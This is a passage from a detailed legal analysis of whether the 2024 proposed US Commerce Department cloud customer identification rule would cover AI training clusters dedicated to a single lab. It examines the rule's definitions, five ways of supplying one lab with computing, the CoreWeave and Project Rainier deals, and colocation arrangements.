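# Does the 2024 proposed US cloud customer identification rule cover AI clusters dedicated to one customer?

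## The proposed rule, its status and the arrangements in question

On 29 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that also administers export controls, proposed a rule titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would apply to American cloud companies that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means they rent out processing, storage or networking on which customers run software of their own choice. These companies would have to identify their customers, verify the foreign ones, and notify the government when a foreign person uses their machines to train a large AI model that could help with hacking.

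Large AI models need clusters of thousands of servers, linked closely enough to work on one job. An AI lab may have a whole cluster to itself for years, while different firms own, house and run it. Such a cluster resembles a cloud service in some respects and a company's private data center in others. Whether the proposed rule would cover it depends on a few definitions, most of which date from January 2021, when the concern was hackers using rented servers.

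### From hackers to AI training

*Executive Order 13984* (Trump, 2021), signed one day before Trump's first term ended, describes how foreign hackers rent servers from American companies, use them to steal data or attack critical infrastructure, and move to new servers before investigators can obtain records through legal process. Foreign resellers of American server capacity make the hackers even harder to trace. The order's main remedy was record-keeping. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose, within 180 days, regulations requiring American providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an Account, meaning a formal business relationship to provide IaaS products with a record of the transactions. A second set of regulations would let the Secretary cut off or restrict Accounts linked to particular foreign persons or jurisdictions.

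Commerce missed the deadline. On 24 September 2021 it published an advance notice, a call for views that comes before a formal proposal, and received 21 comments. Some commenters wanted the widest possible definition of a provider, to catch as much hacking as possible. Others wanted a narrow one that would exclude companies selling only finished software or development platforms. A few doubted the whole idea, arguing that capable hackers would get around an identity check.

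The draft regulation went to White House reviewers on 16 August 2023, according to Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that tracks federal rulemaking. The government's public description of it that autumn mentioned only Order 13984. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety, which expanded the cloud program in section 4.2. Providers would report to Commerce when a foreign person transacts with them to train a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. Their foreign resellers would submit the same reports through the providers and verify their own foreign customers. Biden told Congress in a letter that he was acting on the same national emergency over malicious cyber activity that Trump had addressed in 2021.

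White House reviewers cleared the draft on 19 January 2024, ten days before publication. The dates suggest that Commerce added the AI provisions to a text already under review. Some parts of the draft fit together poorly, which also points to this.

### The four duties

The duties fall on each U.S. IaaS provider, which means any United States person that offers an IaaS product, US resellers included.

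- Each provider would maintain a written customer identification program: procedures for collecting names, addresses, payment details, contact details and IP addresses, and for verifying foreign customers before opening an Account.
- Each provider would ensure that its foreign resellers run programs to the same standard, and would end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that a reseller had failed to repair a fault.
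- Where the Secretary of Commerce finds reasonable grounds to connect a foreign person or a foreign jurisdiction with hacking through American servers, the Secretary could impose a special measure, which is a ban or a set of conditions on the Accounts concerned.
- Each provider would have 15 calendar days to tell Commerce about any transaction that leads, or might lead, to a foreign person training a large AI model of concern or having someone else train one for it.

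Providers would also certify their programs to Commerce every year and keep customer records for at least two years after an Account is closed or last used. A provider with a strong anti-abuse program could apply for an exemption from the identification duties. An exempt provider would still have to file the training reports.

Penalties would come under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions. The maximum civil penalty per violation is the greater of $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. The $250,000 maximum would apply to the rental of a single virtual server, while the maximum for a $1 billion cluster contract would be $2 billion. A willful violation could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

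Much of the proposed rule's detail suits a mass market. Commerce included credit card numbers and virtual currency wallets among the payment records to collect, counted free trials as products, and estimated that an employee would take 20 minutes on average to identify, verify and record a customer. A firm that equips a data hall for one lab will have spent far longer than that with the lab's lawyers, and will already know who its customer is. One could therefore argue that single-customer clusters lie outside the rule's purpose.

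The argument has two weaknesses. First, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave a separate reason for the rule in the preamble, which was the emergence of large-scale computing infrastructure on which hostile actors could train AI models to assist or automate their attacks. *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), the Bureau's press release of that day, opens with the same concern. Second, a provider may know a lab's name without knowing who owns or controls the lab. The provider would also have to identify each beneficial owner, meaning an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. For a privately held lab with several rounds of outside investors, this would take substantial investigation.

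### What has legal force and what does not

The January 2024 text is a proposal, so it does not require any company to give Commerce a customer file or a training report. Its requirements would become binding only if Commerce published a final rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, adding a new subpart D to part 7 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Commerce expected to require compliance within a year of publication.

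The last step with a firm date is the end of the comment period on 29 April 2024 (Akin Gump, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2024). The evidence for what happened afterwards is indirect. The White House budget office published the 2026 Unified Agenda, the federal government's list of planned rules, on 3 July 2026 (Bergeson and Hutton, *EPA’s 2026 Unified Agenda Includes TSCA Rulemakings*, 2026). The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 lists three upcoming rules for the Bureau of Industry and Security, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones, but none on customer identification for cloud companies. It describes the existing part 7 regulations only as a power to block or condition deals in technology from foreign adversaries, without mentioning cloud customers.

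Both facts are consistent with Commerce having left the proposal idle, but they don't prove it, because the statement covers only the most important planned actions, and an agency can finalize or withdraw a rule that never appeared on such a list. It remains unconfirmed whether Commerce has finalized the proposal, withdrawn it or left it pending. Anyone making a compliance decision can check the rule's status in the Unified Agenda and the Federal Register under its identifier, RIN 0694-AJ35.

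Order 13984 has survived at least one change of government. Biden did not include it among the Trump orders he revoked on taking office, as Chemical Facility Security News observed in August 2021. He then built on it in 2023, and Commerce cited it as current authority in January 2024. Trump, who signed it, has been back in office since January 2025. The order therefore probably still stands, though none of this formally confirms its status in 2026. It also depends on the national emergency that President Obama declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity, which lapses unless the President renews it each year. A careful reader would check both the order's current status and whether the emergency has been renewed.

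Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. This ended the instructions to require reports of AI training and to extend identity checks to foreign resellers, along with the delegation of emergency powers to the Secretary for those two purposes. The revocation did not by itself withdraw the proposed rule, which is up to Commerce. It also left in place the instructions on customer identification and special measures, which come from Order 13984.

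It is unclear whether Commerce could still finalize the parts that Biden added. As legal authority for the revised part 7, Commerce cited IEEPA, the National Emergencies Act and Executive Orders 13873 (the 2019 order on foreign technology in American supply chains) and 13984. It did not cite Order 14110 there, although it named that order in the draft's purpose section. The simplest explanation is timing, since the draft was already at the White House when Biden signed Order 14110. Someone who wants to save the AI provisions might still read the omission as a sign that Commerce thought it could act without that order.

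That reading has some support for foreign resellers. Trump's 2021 order, Order 13984, calls for verification of any foreign person "acting as a lessee or sub-lessee" of IaaS products, and section 7 allows the Secretary to issue whatever regulations are necessary to carry out the order's purposes. A check on a reseller's customers fits comfortably within that wording. There is much less support for the training report. Order 13984 doesn't mention AI, its record-keeping provisions concern identity, and Commerce's preamble traced the report only to section 4.2(c) of the revoked order. A lawyer could argue that reports on models built for hacking help to deter hackers, one of the 2021 order's purposes, but a court might reasonably want a firmer basis.

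The definitions matter more than what happens to this draft, because any later rule under Order 13984 would start from the ones that come from that order. Commerce took the meanings of IaaS product, Account, U.S. IaaS product, United States person and foreign person from the order, and its definition of a U.S. IaaS provider clarifies the order's own. If the order is in force, so are the order's definitions. Other terms have a weaker basis. Commerce wrote the definitions of customer and beneficial owner itself and could rewrite them in a final rule. It took foreign reseller, a foreign person that sets up an Account in order to pass IaaS products on to a third party, from the revoked Order 14110, though Trump had already defined a reseller's Account in similar words.

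### The layers of an AI cluster

A cluster is easier to classify under these definitions layer by layer, because a different company can own or run each layer.

The lowest layer is land and power, which means a site, a grid connection, and often substations and backup generators. The next layer is the building, with its cooling plant, electrical rooms and floor space for racks. The building houses the servers and their chips. The most important chips are accelerators, processors designed for the huge volume of arithmetic in AI training, and each server contains several. A network of high-speed links joins the servers so that thousands of chips can work on a single training run, and other links connect the cluster to the outside world.

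The remaining two layers are operation and software. Operation covers installing the machines, watching them for faults, replacing failed parts, updating the low-level software inside the hardware and controlling who can log in. The firm that does this is the operator, whether or not it owns anything in the building. Software includes the operating system, the programs that divide a job among the servers and the lab's own training code.

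Under the definitions, a U.S. IaaS product is an IaaS product that is owned by a United States person or operated within the United States. A foreign company's cluster in Texas can therefore qualify, as can an American company's cluster in Norway, provided that the customer receives an IaaS product in each case.

One of the Bureau of Industry and Security's worked examples for the training report involves a divided cluster. A US company agrees to train an AI model for a foreign company on computing equipment housed in a third firm's building. Commerce would make the US company responsible for the report, and the example assigns no duty to the building's owner. This is a useful hint about how the rule would treat the lower layers, but it does not resolve the harder cases, because Commerce did not specify who owns or operates the equipment.

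### Five ways to supply one lab

The arrangements fall into five types, depending on who owns and who runs each layer. The table shows each type separately, but real contracts will mix them.

| Layer | 1. Full-service cloud | 2. Bare-metal rental | 3. Developer-backed cloud | 4. Lab-held chips | 5. Self-built cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Cloud company | Specialist cloud or its landlord | Developer | Hosting firm | Lab |
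| Building | Cloud company | Specialist cloud or its landlord | Developer | Hosting firm | Lab |
| Chips and servers | Cloud company | Specialist cloud | Cloud company | Lab, as owner or lessee | Lab |
| Network | Cloud company | Specialist cloud | Cloud company | Lab or hosting firm | Lab |
| Operation | Cloud company | Specialist cloud, for the hardware | Cloud company | Hosting firm or a separate operator | Lab |
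| Software | Cloud company at the base, lab above | Lab, from the operating system up | Cloud company at the base, lab above | Mostly the lab | Lab |

In a full-service cloud arrangement, one company owns the site, buys the chips and runs the machines, and the lab logs in to use them. The cluster may have been built for that lab alone, with a layout its engineers helped choose. Commercially, the deal can look more like a construction project than a cloud subscription, but the lab is still using computers that someone else owns and maintains, as any cloud customer does.

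Bare-metal rental is a more basic version of that service. A bare-metal server is a physical machine that a provider rents to one customer without dividing it into virtual machines. A specialist cloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, supplies thousands of these servers and the network connecting them. The lab installs its own operating system and all other software. The specialist cloud keeps the hardware running but otherwise sees little of what the lab does, which affects how much it could report about a training run.

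In a developer-backed cloud, the landlord is a separate developer that finds the land, secures the power, constructs the building and leases it to a cloud company. The cloud company fills the building with chips and sells the computing to the lab. It is the developer's tenant under one contract and the lab's supplier under another, and the lab may have no agreement with the developer. The firm named on the building is therefore the wrong starting point for an analysis.

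With lab-held chips, the lab itself owns the processors or leases them from a finance company, and another firm houses them. In the simplest version, colocation, the hosting firm rents out space, power and cooling, and the lab's own staff look after the machines. In fuller versions, the hosting firm or a separate operator installs the servers, replaces failed parts and manages the network. As the firm takes on more of this work, it becomes less like a landlord and more like a cloud company, but the definitions contain no obvious dividing line between the two.

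Leasing chips from a finance company is also close to bare-metal rental, since in both arrangements a lab may pay a monthly sum for chips that belong to someone else. A specialist cloud supplies working servers and maintains them, whereas a finance company supplies title and credit, and the lab has to find another firm to do the rest. But if the finance company and the hosting firm belong to the same group, and the lab signs both contracts on the same day, it gets nearly the same service as it would from a specialist cloud. A test based only on who holds title could still produce different results for the two arrangements.

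In a self-built cluster, the lab fills every role in the table. No outside company supplies computing to the lab, so there is no Account and no customer in the ordinary sense. The roles can be less clear if the lab places its data centers in subsidiaries, hires contractors to staff them, or sells spare capacity to other companies. In the last case, the lab is itself offering computing.

The five arrangements could look identical inside the data center, with the same racks and chips running one lab's jobs. They differ in their contracts, so an analyst should begin with those and take the questions in this order.

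1. Does the lab receive an IaaS product, meaning basic computing resources on which it can run software of its own choice, and does it matter that no one else shares them?
2. If the lab owns or leases the chips, does the firm that houses or runs them supply computing resources, or only space, power and labor?
3. Which firm in the chain of contracts is the U.S. IaaS provider, who is its customer, and does anyone in between resell the product?
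4. Is the customer, or any of its beneficial owners, a foreign person?
5. Will anyone use the cluster to train a large AI model by, for or on behalf of a foreign person?

Asking the questions in this order saves work. If nobody supplies the lab with an IaaS product, as in a plain self-built cluster, there is no Account to open and no customer to verify, so the lab's ownership is irrelevant. If a US provider does supply one, but the customer and all its beneficial owners are United States persons, the identification duties end at the fourth question. The fifth question needs a separate answer even if the provider has won an exemption from customer identification. It can also come up again during the contract, because a change in the plans for a model can make a previously unreportable transaction reportable.

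## Bare-metal servers and whole clusters reserved for one customer

Under the proposed rule, a whole cluster rented to an AI lab would normally count as an IaaS product, even if no other customer ever uses the machines. The definition explicitly includes bare-metal servers and does not limit how many one customer may rent. The best argument against this is that a provider does not "offer" anything to "a consumer" when it builds a campus under a single negotiated contract. That argument relies more on the rule's history than on its wording.

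### The definition, phrase by phrase

In proposed section 7.301, the Bureau of Industry and Security defined an IaaS product as a product or service that is offered to a consumer, provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources", and lets the consumer deploy and run "software that is not predefined, including operating systems and applications". The rest of the definition describes what a consumer typically controls and states that the term includes managed, unmanaged, virtualized and dedicated services.

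Commerce did not define "consumer", but the word cannot be limited to its ordinary meaning of a private individual, which would exclude every AI lab. Under the proposed rule, a customer can be an entity, and the provider would have to record that entity's principal place of business, the jurisdiction under whose laws it was organized and the names of its beneficial owners. "Consumer" also has an established technical use. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), a reference document from the government's technical standards institute, used the word for anyone who uses a cloud service and gave a company's business units as an example.

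The proposed rule doesn't define "offered" either. The only guidance is that complimentary and trial offerings count, so a service can be "offered" free of charge. Whether a custom-built cluster is "offered" at all is a harder question, discussed below.

The list of computing resources ends in "or", so a service that provided only storage or only processing would be enough. A single-customer cluster usually provides everything on the list, because the lab gets accelerators for processing, disks for storage and a network connecting the servers. Electricity, cooling and floor space are not on the list and would be hard to classify as computing resources. Their absence matters a great deal when the lab brings its own chips instead of using working servers supplied by the provider.

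The phrase "not predefined" is mainly what separates infrastructure from other cloud services. A person who edits a spreadsheet in a web browser uses a program that the provider chose and wrote. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order*, a law firm's note to clients, gives spreadsheet processing as an example of a predefined task and concludes that companies selling such software would fall outside the definition. A lab that runs its own training code on rented servers is using software that the provider did not predefine.

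It is unclear whether the proposed rule covers clusters on which the provider also supplies the operating system and the program that assigns jobs to servers. The words "including operating systems and applications" could mean that the consumer must be able to install both, or they could be two examples of software, either of which would be enough. On the stricter reading, a lab that can run its own code but cannot change the operating system doesn't receive an IaaS product. Its service would be closer to platform as a service, in which the provider supplies a ready environment and the customer adds applications.

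BSA (2024), a software industry association, told Commerce that the words "not predefined" in the definition appear to exclude platform services as well as finished software, because the customer uses the provider's platform. But Mell and Grance describe platform customers as deploying applications they wrote or acquired themselves, which people wouldn't ordinarily call predefined. If the definition does exclude platforms, the better reason is that their customers can't install an operating system.

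BSA asked Commerce to write the exclusion into the rule. Its suggested wording covers platform services that a provider supplies primarily so that customers can use its integrated software tools. A lab rents a cluster primarily for the chips, so even if Commerce had adopted this wording, the exclusion would probably not have applied to an AI cluster that came with some of the provider's software.

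The proposed definition includes both "managed" services, in which the provider is responsible for some aspects of configuration or maintenance, and "unmanaged" services, in which it is responsible only for making sure that the product is available. A provider can therefore be selling infrastructure whether it looks after the operating system or delivers bare servers and leaves the rest to the lab.

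The last pair, "virtualized" and "dedicated", deals directly with exclusive use. A virtualized service splits a physical machine into virtual computers that different customers can rent. In a dedicated service, the provider gives all of a physical machine's computing power to "a single person", and the definition's example is bare-metal servers. The law firm Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) restates this clause with the same example, and the law firm Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer, Other Requirements for IaaS Providers* quotes it in full.

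In the proposed rule, a "single person" can be an organization. The rule defines a person as an individual or an entity, and an entity can be a corporation, a joint venture, a group or a subgroup. An AI lab is therefore a single person, and a lab together with its subsidiaries may be one too. Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* could mislead readers on this point because it describes dedicated machines as those provided to "an individual person". Commerce defined "individual" as a natural person and did not use that word in the clause.

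Some arrangements match neither description exactly. A cloud company may install a thin layer of virtualization software on a server and give one customer a single virtual computer that takes up the whole machine, so the server is neither split nor bare. The definition would still cover this service if it meets the three basic conditions. Commerce wrote that the term "is inclusive of" virtualized and dedicated services, so these are examples of IaaS products, and a service does not have to match either one.

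### From one server to a whole cluster

If a provider reserves 100,000 chips for one lab and each server holds eight, the lab has 12,500 servers to itself. Each server, taken alone, is a machine whose total computing resources go to a single person. The list of computing resources also includes the storage attached to the servers and the network that connects them.

A provider would struggle to argue that 12,500 dedicated servers together fall outside the definition, because the text contains no maximum size and no exception for machines that run one job together. If the lab had ordered the same servers one at a time through a website, each would clearly be an IaaS product. Ordering them together changes the price and the paperwork, but the lab still receives processing on which it can run its own code.

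Small departures from exclusive use do not affect whether the rule covers the cluster either. The provider might keep 2 percent of the servers as spares to replace machines that fail. The lab would then have 12,250 servers at any moment and the provider 250, with individual machines moving between the two groups. The provider might also sell some idle capacity to other customers at night. The cluster would then no longer be strictly dedicated, but a shared cluster is an even more typical cloud service.

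Commerce did not define "physical machine," and the term's meaning is less clear for a rack of 72 chips with links fast enough that software can treat the whole rack as a single large computer. Suppose the rack consists of 18 trays with four chips each, and each tray has its own processor and operating system. The tray could count as the machine because it can start up and fail on its own, or the rack could because the lab buys and programs it as a unit.

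A cluster of 100,000 chips contains 25,000 machines if each tray counts as one, but only 1,389 if each rack does. The legal result is the same either way for a cluster reserved for one lab, because the lab doesn't share any tray or rack with another customer.

Whether a rack counts as one machine could matter only where a provider divides the rack. If the rack is one machine, a lab that rents nine of its 18 trays has half a machine, and that half is separate hardware, not a virtual computer. Neither "virtualized" nor "dedicated" describes this well. But the lab can still run its own software on basic computing resources, so the three conditions are met.

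A provider's duties are also unlikely to grow with the number of machines, because providers would identify customers and keep records by Account rather than by machine. One contract between a provider and a lab would most naturally create one Account, whether the cluster contains 1,389 machines or 25,000.

### How the definition differs from NIST's account of cloud computing

Some people in the industry may object that a cluster with one customer isn't really a cloud. They usually cite Mell and Grance's 2011 definition, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published as Special Publication 800-145.

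NIST's description of infrastructure as a service is so close to the one in the proposed rule that the 2021 order was very likely based on it. In the NIST version, the consumer can "provision processing, storage, networks, and other fundamental computing resources" and run "arbitrary software". The order changed "arbitrary" to "not predefined" and "and" to "or", and added descriptions of managed, unmanaged, virtualized and dedicated services.

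The larger difference is that the order left out the five essential characteristics that Mell and Grance attribute to all cloud computing, including infrastructure as a service. A typical single-customer cluster has some of these characteristics and lacks others.

| NIST characteristic | Meaning | Does a single-customer cluster have it? |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand self-service | The consumer obtains capacity automatically, without dealing with the provider's staff | Partly: the lab starts jobs itself but has to negotiate for more servers |
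| Broad network access | The consumer reaches the service over a network by standard means | Usually |
| Resource pooling | The provider serves many consumers from the same pool of machines | Not among outside customers, though the lab's own teams may share |
| Rapid elasticity | Capacity grows and shrinks quickly with demand | Rarely: the number of chips is fixed until the provider installs more |
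| Measured service | The system meters the use of resources | Usually, even if the lab pays a fixed fee |

On a strict reading, the cluster fails the NIST test on elasticity and perhaps on pooling. But exclusive use does not by itself disqualify it, because the NIST definition includes private clouds, which serve a single organization with several internal consumers. A third party may own and run a private cloud, on or off the organization's premises. A cluster that a cloud company runs for one lab fits this description well if the lab's research teams share it as a pool.

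Bare-metal rental fits the NIST definition of a cloud less easily. In that definition, Mell and Grance divide a cloud into a physical layer of hardware and an abstraction layer, the software that makes the hardware behave like a cloud. A lab that rents a bare-metal cluster often installs that software itself. One could argue that the provider supplies only hardware, which the lab turns into a private cloud. In that case, the provider might not be selling a cloud service under the NIST definition.

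None of this would help a provider under the proposed rule. Its definition of an IaaS product does not contain the word "cloud" or refer to pooling, elasticity or self-service. Internet access is part of the description of virtualized services but not of dedicated ones, so a lab that reaches its cluster through a private cable would be treated the same as one that logs in over the internet.

Commerce explained "infrastructure as a service" in the proposed rule, which weakens any argument by a provider that the five characteristics come with it as a technical term. That argument would be reasonable if the rule had left the term unexplained. Because Commerce's wording is so close to Mell and Grance's, the omissions are harder to dismiss as an oversight. Commerce also added a reference to bare-metal servers, which the provider does not pool between customers, and this is hard to reconcile with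 an unstated pooling requirement. Mell and Grance wrote their definition as guidance for federal agencies and a basis for comparing services, and expressly did not intend it to constrain how anyone delivers a service or runs a business.

### The argument that a custom-built campus is not "offered to a consumer"

The strongest argument against coverage is that the lab receives computing resources, but nobody "offered" them in the relevant sense. A company offers a service when it puts that service on the market for customers to take up. For a campus dedicated to one lab, the two sides may instead negotiate for months over the site, chips, network layout and delivery dates, and no other customer could order the result. The nearby mention of free trials suggests that the drafters were thinking of services sold from a catalog, since providers don't offer free trials of a whole campus.

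The rule's history supports this view. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the difficulty of tracking hackers partly to the "temporary registration and ease of replacement" of rented servers. A lab with a multi-year contract for thousands of servers in a known building cannot easily move to new ones. Commerce also based its cost estimates on providers that would each open between 100 and 1,000 new Accounts a year subject to the rule, far more than a firm that builds clusters for a handful of labs would open.

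The wording, however, is "offered to a consumer", so one consumer is enough. The drafters did not limit it to services offered to the public, although they had a model for that narrower wording in the NIST document, which defines a public cloud as one for "open use by the general public".

A negotiated contract also involves an offer in the ordinary sense, because the provider proposes to supply a set amount of computing at a set price and the lab agrees. If the lab invites bids, each bid is an offer. Sometimes the lab's lawyers draft the final document and the provider signs last, so that in strict contract law the lab made the offer, but it would be strange if the rule's coverage depended on who signed first.

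Other parts of the proposed rule also fit large contracts. It defines an Account as a "formal business relationship", which describes a five-year agreement between two companies at least as well as a website sign-up form. Commerce also told providers to design their identification programs around the types of product they offer and the various ways of opening Accounts, which would make little sense if every covered Account were opened in the same way.

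The "dedicated" clause includes bare-metal servers, which shows that a service for one person can be an IaaS product. It doesn't prove that a provider "offers" a cluster that it designed for one lab and would sell to nobody else, because many bare-metal servers are catalog items that any customer can order from a price list.

The rule's purpose gives only limited support to a provider arguing that its dedicated clusters aren't covered. By 2024 Commerce was also worried about large-scale computing infrastructure. It wrote in the preamble that US IaaS providers and foreign resellers "provide access as a service" to this infrastructure, which assumes that companies renting out very large clusters are already IaaS providers. If custom-built clusters were outside the definition, the proposed report on AI training would miss many of the runs Commerce most wanted to know about.

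The better reading is that the proposed rule covers clusters reserved for one customer. Its definition dates from a 2021 order that included dedicated machines and set no limit on the length or size of a rental. The concern about AI training comes from a later Biden order, which Trump revoked. If Commerce now issued a rule under the 2021 order alone, a provider could argue that only that order's original concern, disposable servers, should guide the reading of "offered". That would be a fair point about purpose, but the provider would still be asking for an exception that the text does not contain. Commerce could remove the doubt with one sentence in a final rule.

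If the proposed rule covers dedicated clusters, it would require the provider to collect information on a foreign customer before opening an Account, the relationship established to provide the service. On the most natural reading, that relationship begins when the parties sign the contract, which for a new campus may be a year or more before the first server works. A provider that waited until the customer's first login would probably be late.

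### What commenters and law firms made of the definition's breadth

In the preamble, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security called the definition "expansive" and gave examples of covered services that are quite different from rented servers. They include content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to users; proxy services, which pass on a user's traffic; and domain name resolution, which turns a web address into a server's numerical address. The bureau excluded domain name registration, reasoning that a registrar does not provide the customer with any basic computing resource.

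These examples attracted much of the criticism. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members include cloud providers, data centers and web hosts, argued that they contradict the definition. A customer of a content delivery network can choose which files the network copies but can't run an operating system or other software on it. Customers can't run software on a virtual private network either, which might count as a proxy service although it only encrypts and carries traffic. CTA (2024), the trade association for consumer technology companies, asked Commerce to exclude content delivery, proxy and name resolution services, along with blockchain products.

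The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also complained that Commerce had not defined "software" or "predefined". Another NIST publication defines software as programs and their associated data. Under that definition, a person who uploads a blog post or a family photograph might be deploying software that is not predefined. The coalition regarded this as absurd, but it pointed out that the Motion Picture Association had already argued, in comments on the 2021 notice, that web hosting and domain registration met the definition. The Consumer Choice Center (2024), a consumer advocacy group, similarly concluded that essentially any cloud service would be covered. The US-China Business Council (USCBC, 2024) called the IaaS provisions overly broad and unclear.

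Wilson Sonsini read the basic definition more narrowly. It thought the "not predefined" condition pointed to a fairly small group: the well-known large cloud companies, certain data center operators and some firms that keep the internet functioning. But it thought the preamble's examples could bring in many smaller companies. The firm's list of businesses that might want to comment included providers of "large-scale AI-focused compute services", which fairly describes a specialist cloud.

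Estimates of how many firms the rule would affect show how uncertain the limits of its coverage were. Commerce's estimates ranged from 25 providers to 1,837. It reached the high figure by adding all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although it thought most of them did not sell IaaS products. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought a different census category, for hosting and data processing companies, was a much closer match. That category contained more than 17,000 entities.

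Most of this dispute does not affect single-customer clusters, because the critics were mainly concerned with services whose customers cannot run their own software, or can barely do so. Renting thousands of servers to a lab that installs its own programs fits well within the definition on any of these readings. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also suggested that the standards for identity checks should reflect a service's computing power and the likelihood of its misuse. An AI cluster would rank above almost everything else that providers sell in computing power. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, objected to broad definitions in the AI provisions, such as that of "training run", but not to the definition of an IaaS product.

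If Commerce limited the definition to services offered to the general public, or added NIST's requirement of rapid elasticity, many single-customer clusters could fall outside it. Either change would matter more to AI labs and their suppliers than a tighter definition of "software", which would not affect whether those clusters are covered.

### CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Amazon's Project Rainier

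Two well-known arrangements show which facts an analyst would need. CoreWeave, an American specialist cloud provider, has contracts to supply OpenAI with computing power. Amazon, whose cloud division serves businesses of all kinds, built a cluster called Project Rainier for Anthropic.

Announcements of such deals tend to lead with the number of chips, the power capacity in megawatts, the price and the length of the contract. None of these determines whether the lab receives an IaaS product, because the definition sets no threshold for any of them. A site of any power capacity, for example, could house either a cloud company's servers or a lab's own. However, the price would affect the maximum civil penalty.

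CoreWeave supplies OpenAI with an IaaS product if it holds the servers, keeps them working and lets OpenAI run its own software on them. Servers reserved entirely for OpenAI would be dedicated machines, however many there are. The service would be covered whether it is managed or unmanaged, which depends on how much of the configuration CoreWeave handles. The result could change if, under one of the contracts, OpenAI held the chips itself and CoreWeave only housed them, so an analyst should check each contract separately.

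Amazon's sales to the public weaken the argument that Project Rainier is not "offered" to a consumer. If Anthropic uses a type of server that other Amazon customers can order, Amazon plainly offers the product, and only the quantity is unusual. The argument would be stronger if Amazon had developed a configuration that it sold only to Anthropic. Even then, the better reading of "offered to a consumer" would cover it, provided that Anthropic can run its own software on the machines. Adding a virtualization layer or letting other customers use spare capacity would not change this.

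The parts of the contract most likely to settle whether a lab receives an IaaS product are the description of the service, the clause on title to the equipment, and the terms on who may install software. Pricing is also useful evidence, since a price per chip-hour or per server suggests that the lab is buying computing, while a price per kilowatt of power capacity suggests that it is renting space for its own machines. If either lab receives an IaaS product, its supplier would have to use reasonable due diligence to determine whether the lab and all its beneficial owners are United States persons. The supplier's other identification duties for that Account would apply until it determined that they all are.

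## When the lab owns or leases the chips and another firm runs them

If an AI lab owns its chips and pays another firm to house them, that firm would usually not be supplying an IaaS product under the proposed rule, because it provides space, power and perhaps labor, while the lab already owns the computing resources. This becomes less certain as the firm takes over more of the work, and the firm may be supplying an IaaS product if it adds its own storage or networking. If the lab leases the chips, the answer depends on whether the lessor delivers equipment or working servers.

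Neither of the two sentences Commerce wrote about control over the hardware sets the limit of the definition, though control looks like the natural test for these cases.

### Two sentences about control

After listing the conditions for an IaaS product, the Department of Commerce added that the consumer "typically does not manage or control most of the underlying hardware". In the rule's explanatory preamble, it said the definition includes "all service offerings" in which the consumer does not control the hardware but "contracts with a third party to provide access to this hardware".

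The first sentence does not exempt a lab that controls its own chips, because it describes only what is "typically" true of IaaS consumers. Similarly, tenants typically do not control the boiler, but one who does is still a tenant. The sentence also refers to "most of" the hardware, so even a typical consumer may control some of it.

The drafting history supports this. Under NIST's 2011 definition, the probable model for the wording, the consumer does not manage or control the underlying cloud infrastructure. Trump's 2021 order added "typically" and "most of", and Commerce copied that version. The drafters may have had bare-metal servers in mind, because a customer with a whole physical machine controls more of the infrastructure than a customer with a virtual one.

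The preamble sentence has a different limitation. Under it, a service is covered if the customer pays someone else for access to hardware the customer does not control. The sentence leaves open whether a service is covered when the customer does control the hardware. A lab could find an exemption there only by reading "includes all" as "includes only".

Even read as a sufficient condition, the preamble's sentence is too broad to take literally. It would cover webmail, since a webmail user has a contract to use servers she doesn't control. The rule's own conditions would exclude webmail because she can't run software of her choice on those servers, and the preamble would not become part of the Code of Federal Regulations. The sentence is still useful evidence that Commerce had in mind customers who pay for access to someone else's machines.

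### What the outside firm provides, and who pays for upkeep

In these cases, coverage depends mainly on whether the product "provides" processing, storage, networks or other fundamental computing resources, so the useful question is what the outside firm gives the lab that the lab did not already have.

Commerce reasoned this way when it excluded domain name registrars because they don't provide any computing resource. A test based on control alone would have pointed towards covering them, since a registrar's customers have no control over its computers.

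The preamble's opening description of IaaS is a second guide to what the rule covers. The Department of Commerce writes that customers run software on "servers offered for rent or lease" without having to assume the servers' "direct maintenance and operating costs". Trump's order has nearly the same sentence, except that customers have no "responsibility" for those costs. Commerce's "direct" is more accurate, because every cloud customer pays for maintenance indirectly through the price.

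This description is background, not a legal condition, but it helps when "provides" is ambiguous. The question then becomes who pays when a server breaks, which the contract usually specifies. A specialist cloud that rents out bare-metal servers replaces broken parts at its own expense. A lab that owns the servers pays for the parts, or pays a contractor to fit them, and also bears the loss in value as the chips age.

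### A landlord that supplies the building, power and cooling

In plain colocation, where the lab's own staff look after its servers, the case against coverage is strong. The landlord supplies nothing on the list of computing resources, which puts it in the same position as the registrar, and the lab bears the direct costs of its servers. The rule's duties also fit a landlord badly. Under its customer identification program, a provider would have to collect the IP addresses from which a foreign customer uses or administers its Account. In its certification to Commerce, it would have to describe its tools for detecting malicious activity and large training runs. A landlord doesn't run the login system and can observe little about the computing beyond how much power it draws. These duties could still apply to a landlord even if they were hard to perform, but they suggest that the drafters were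 thinking of firms that run servers.

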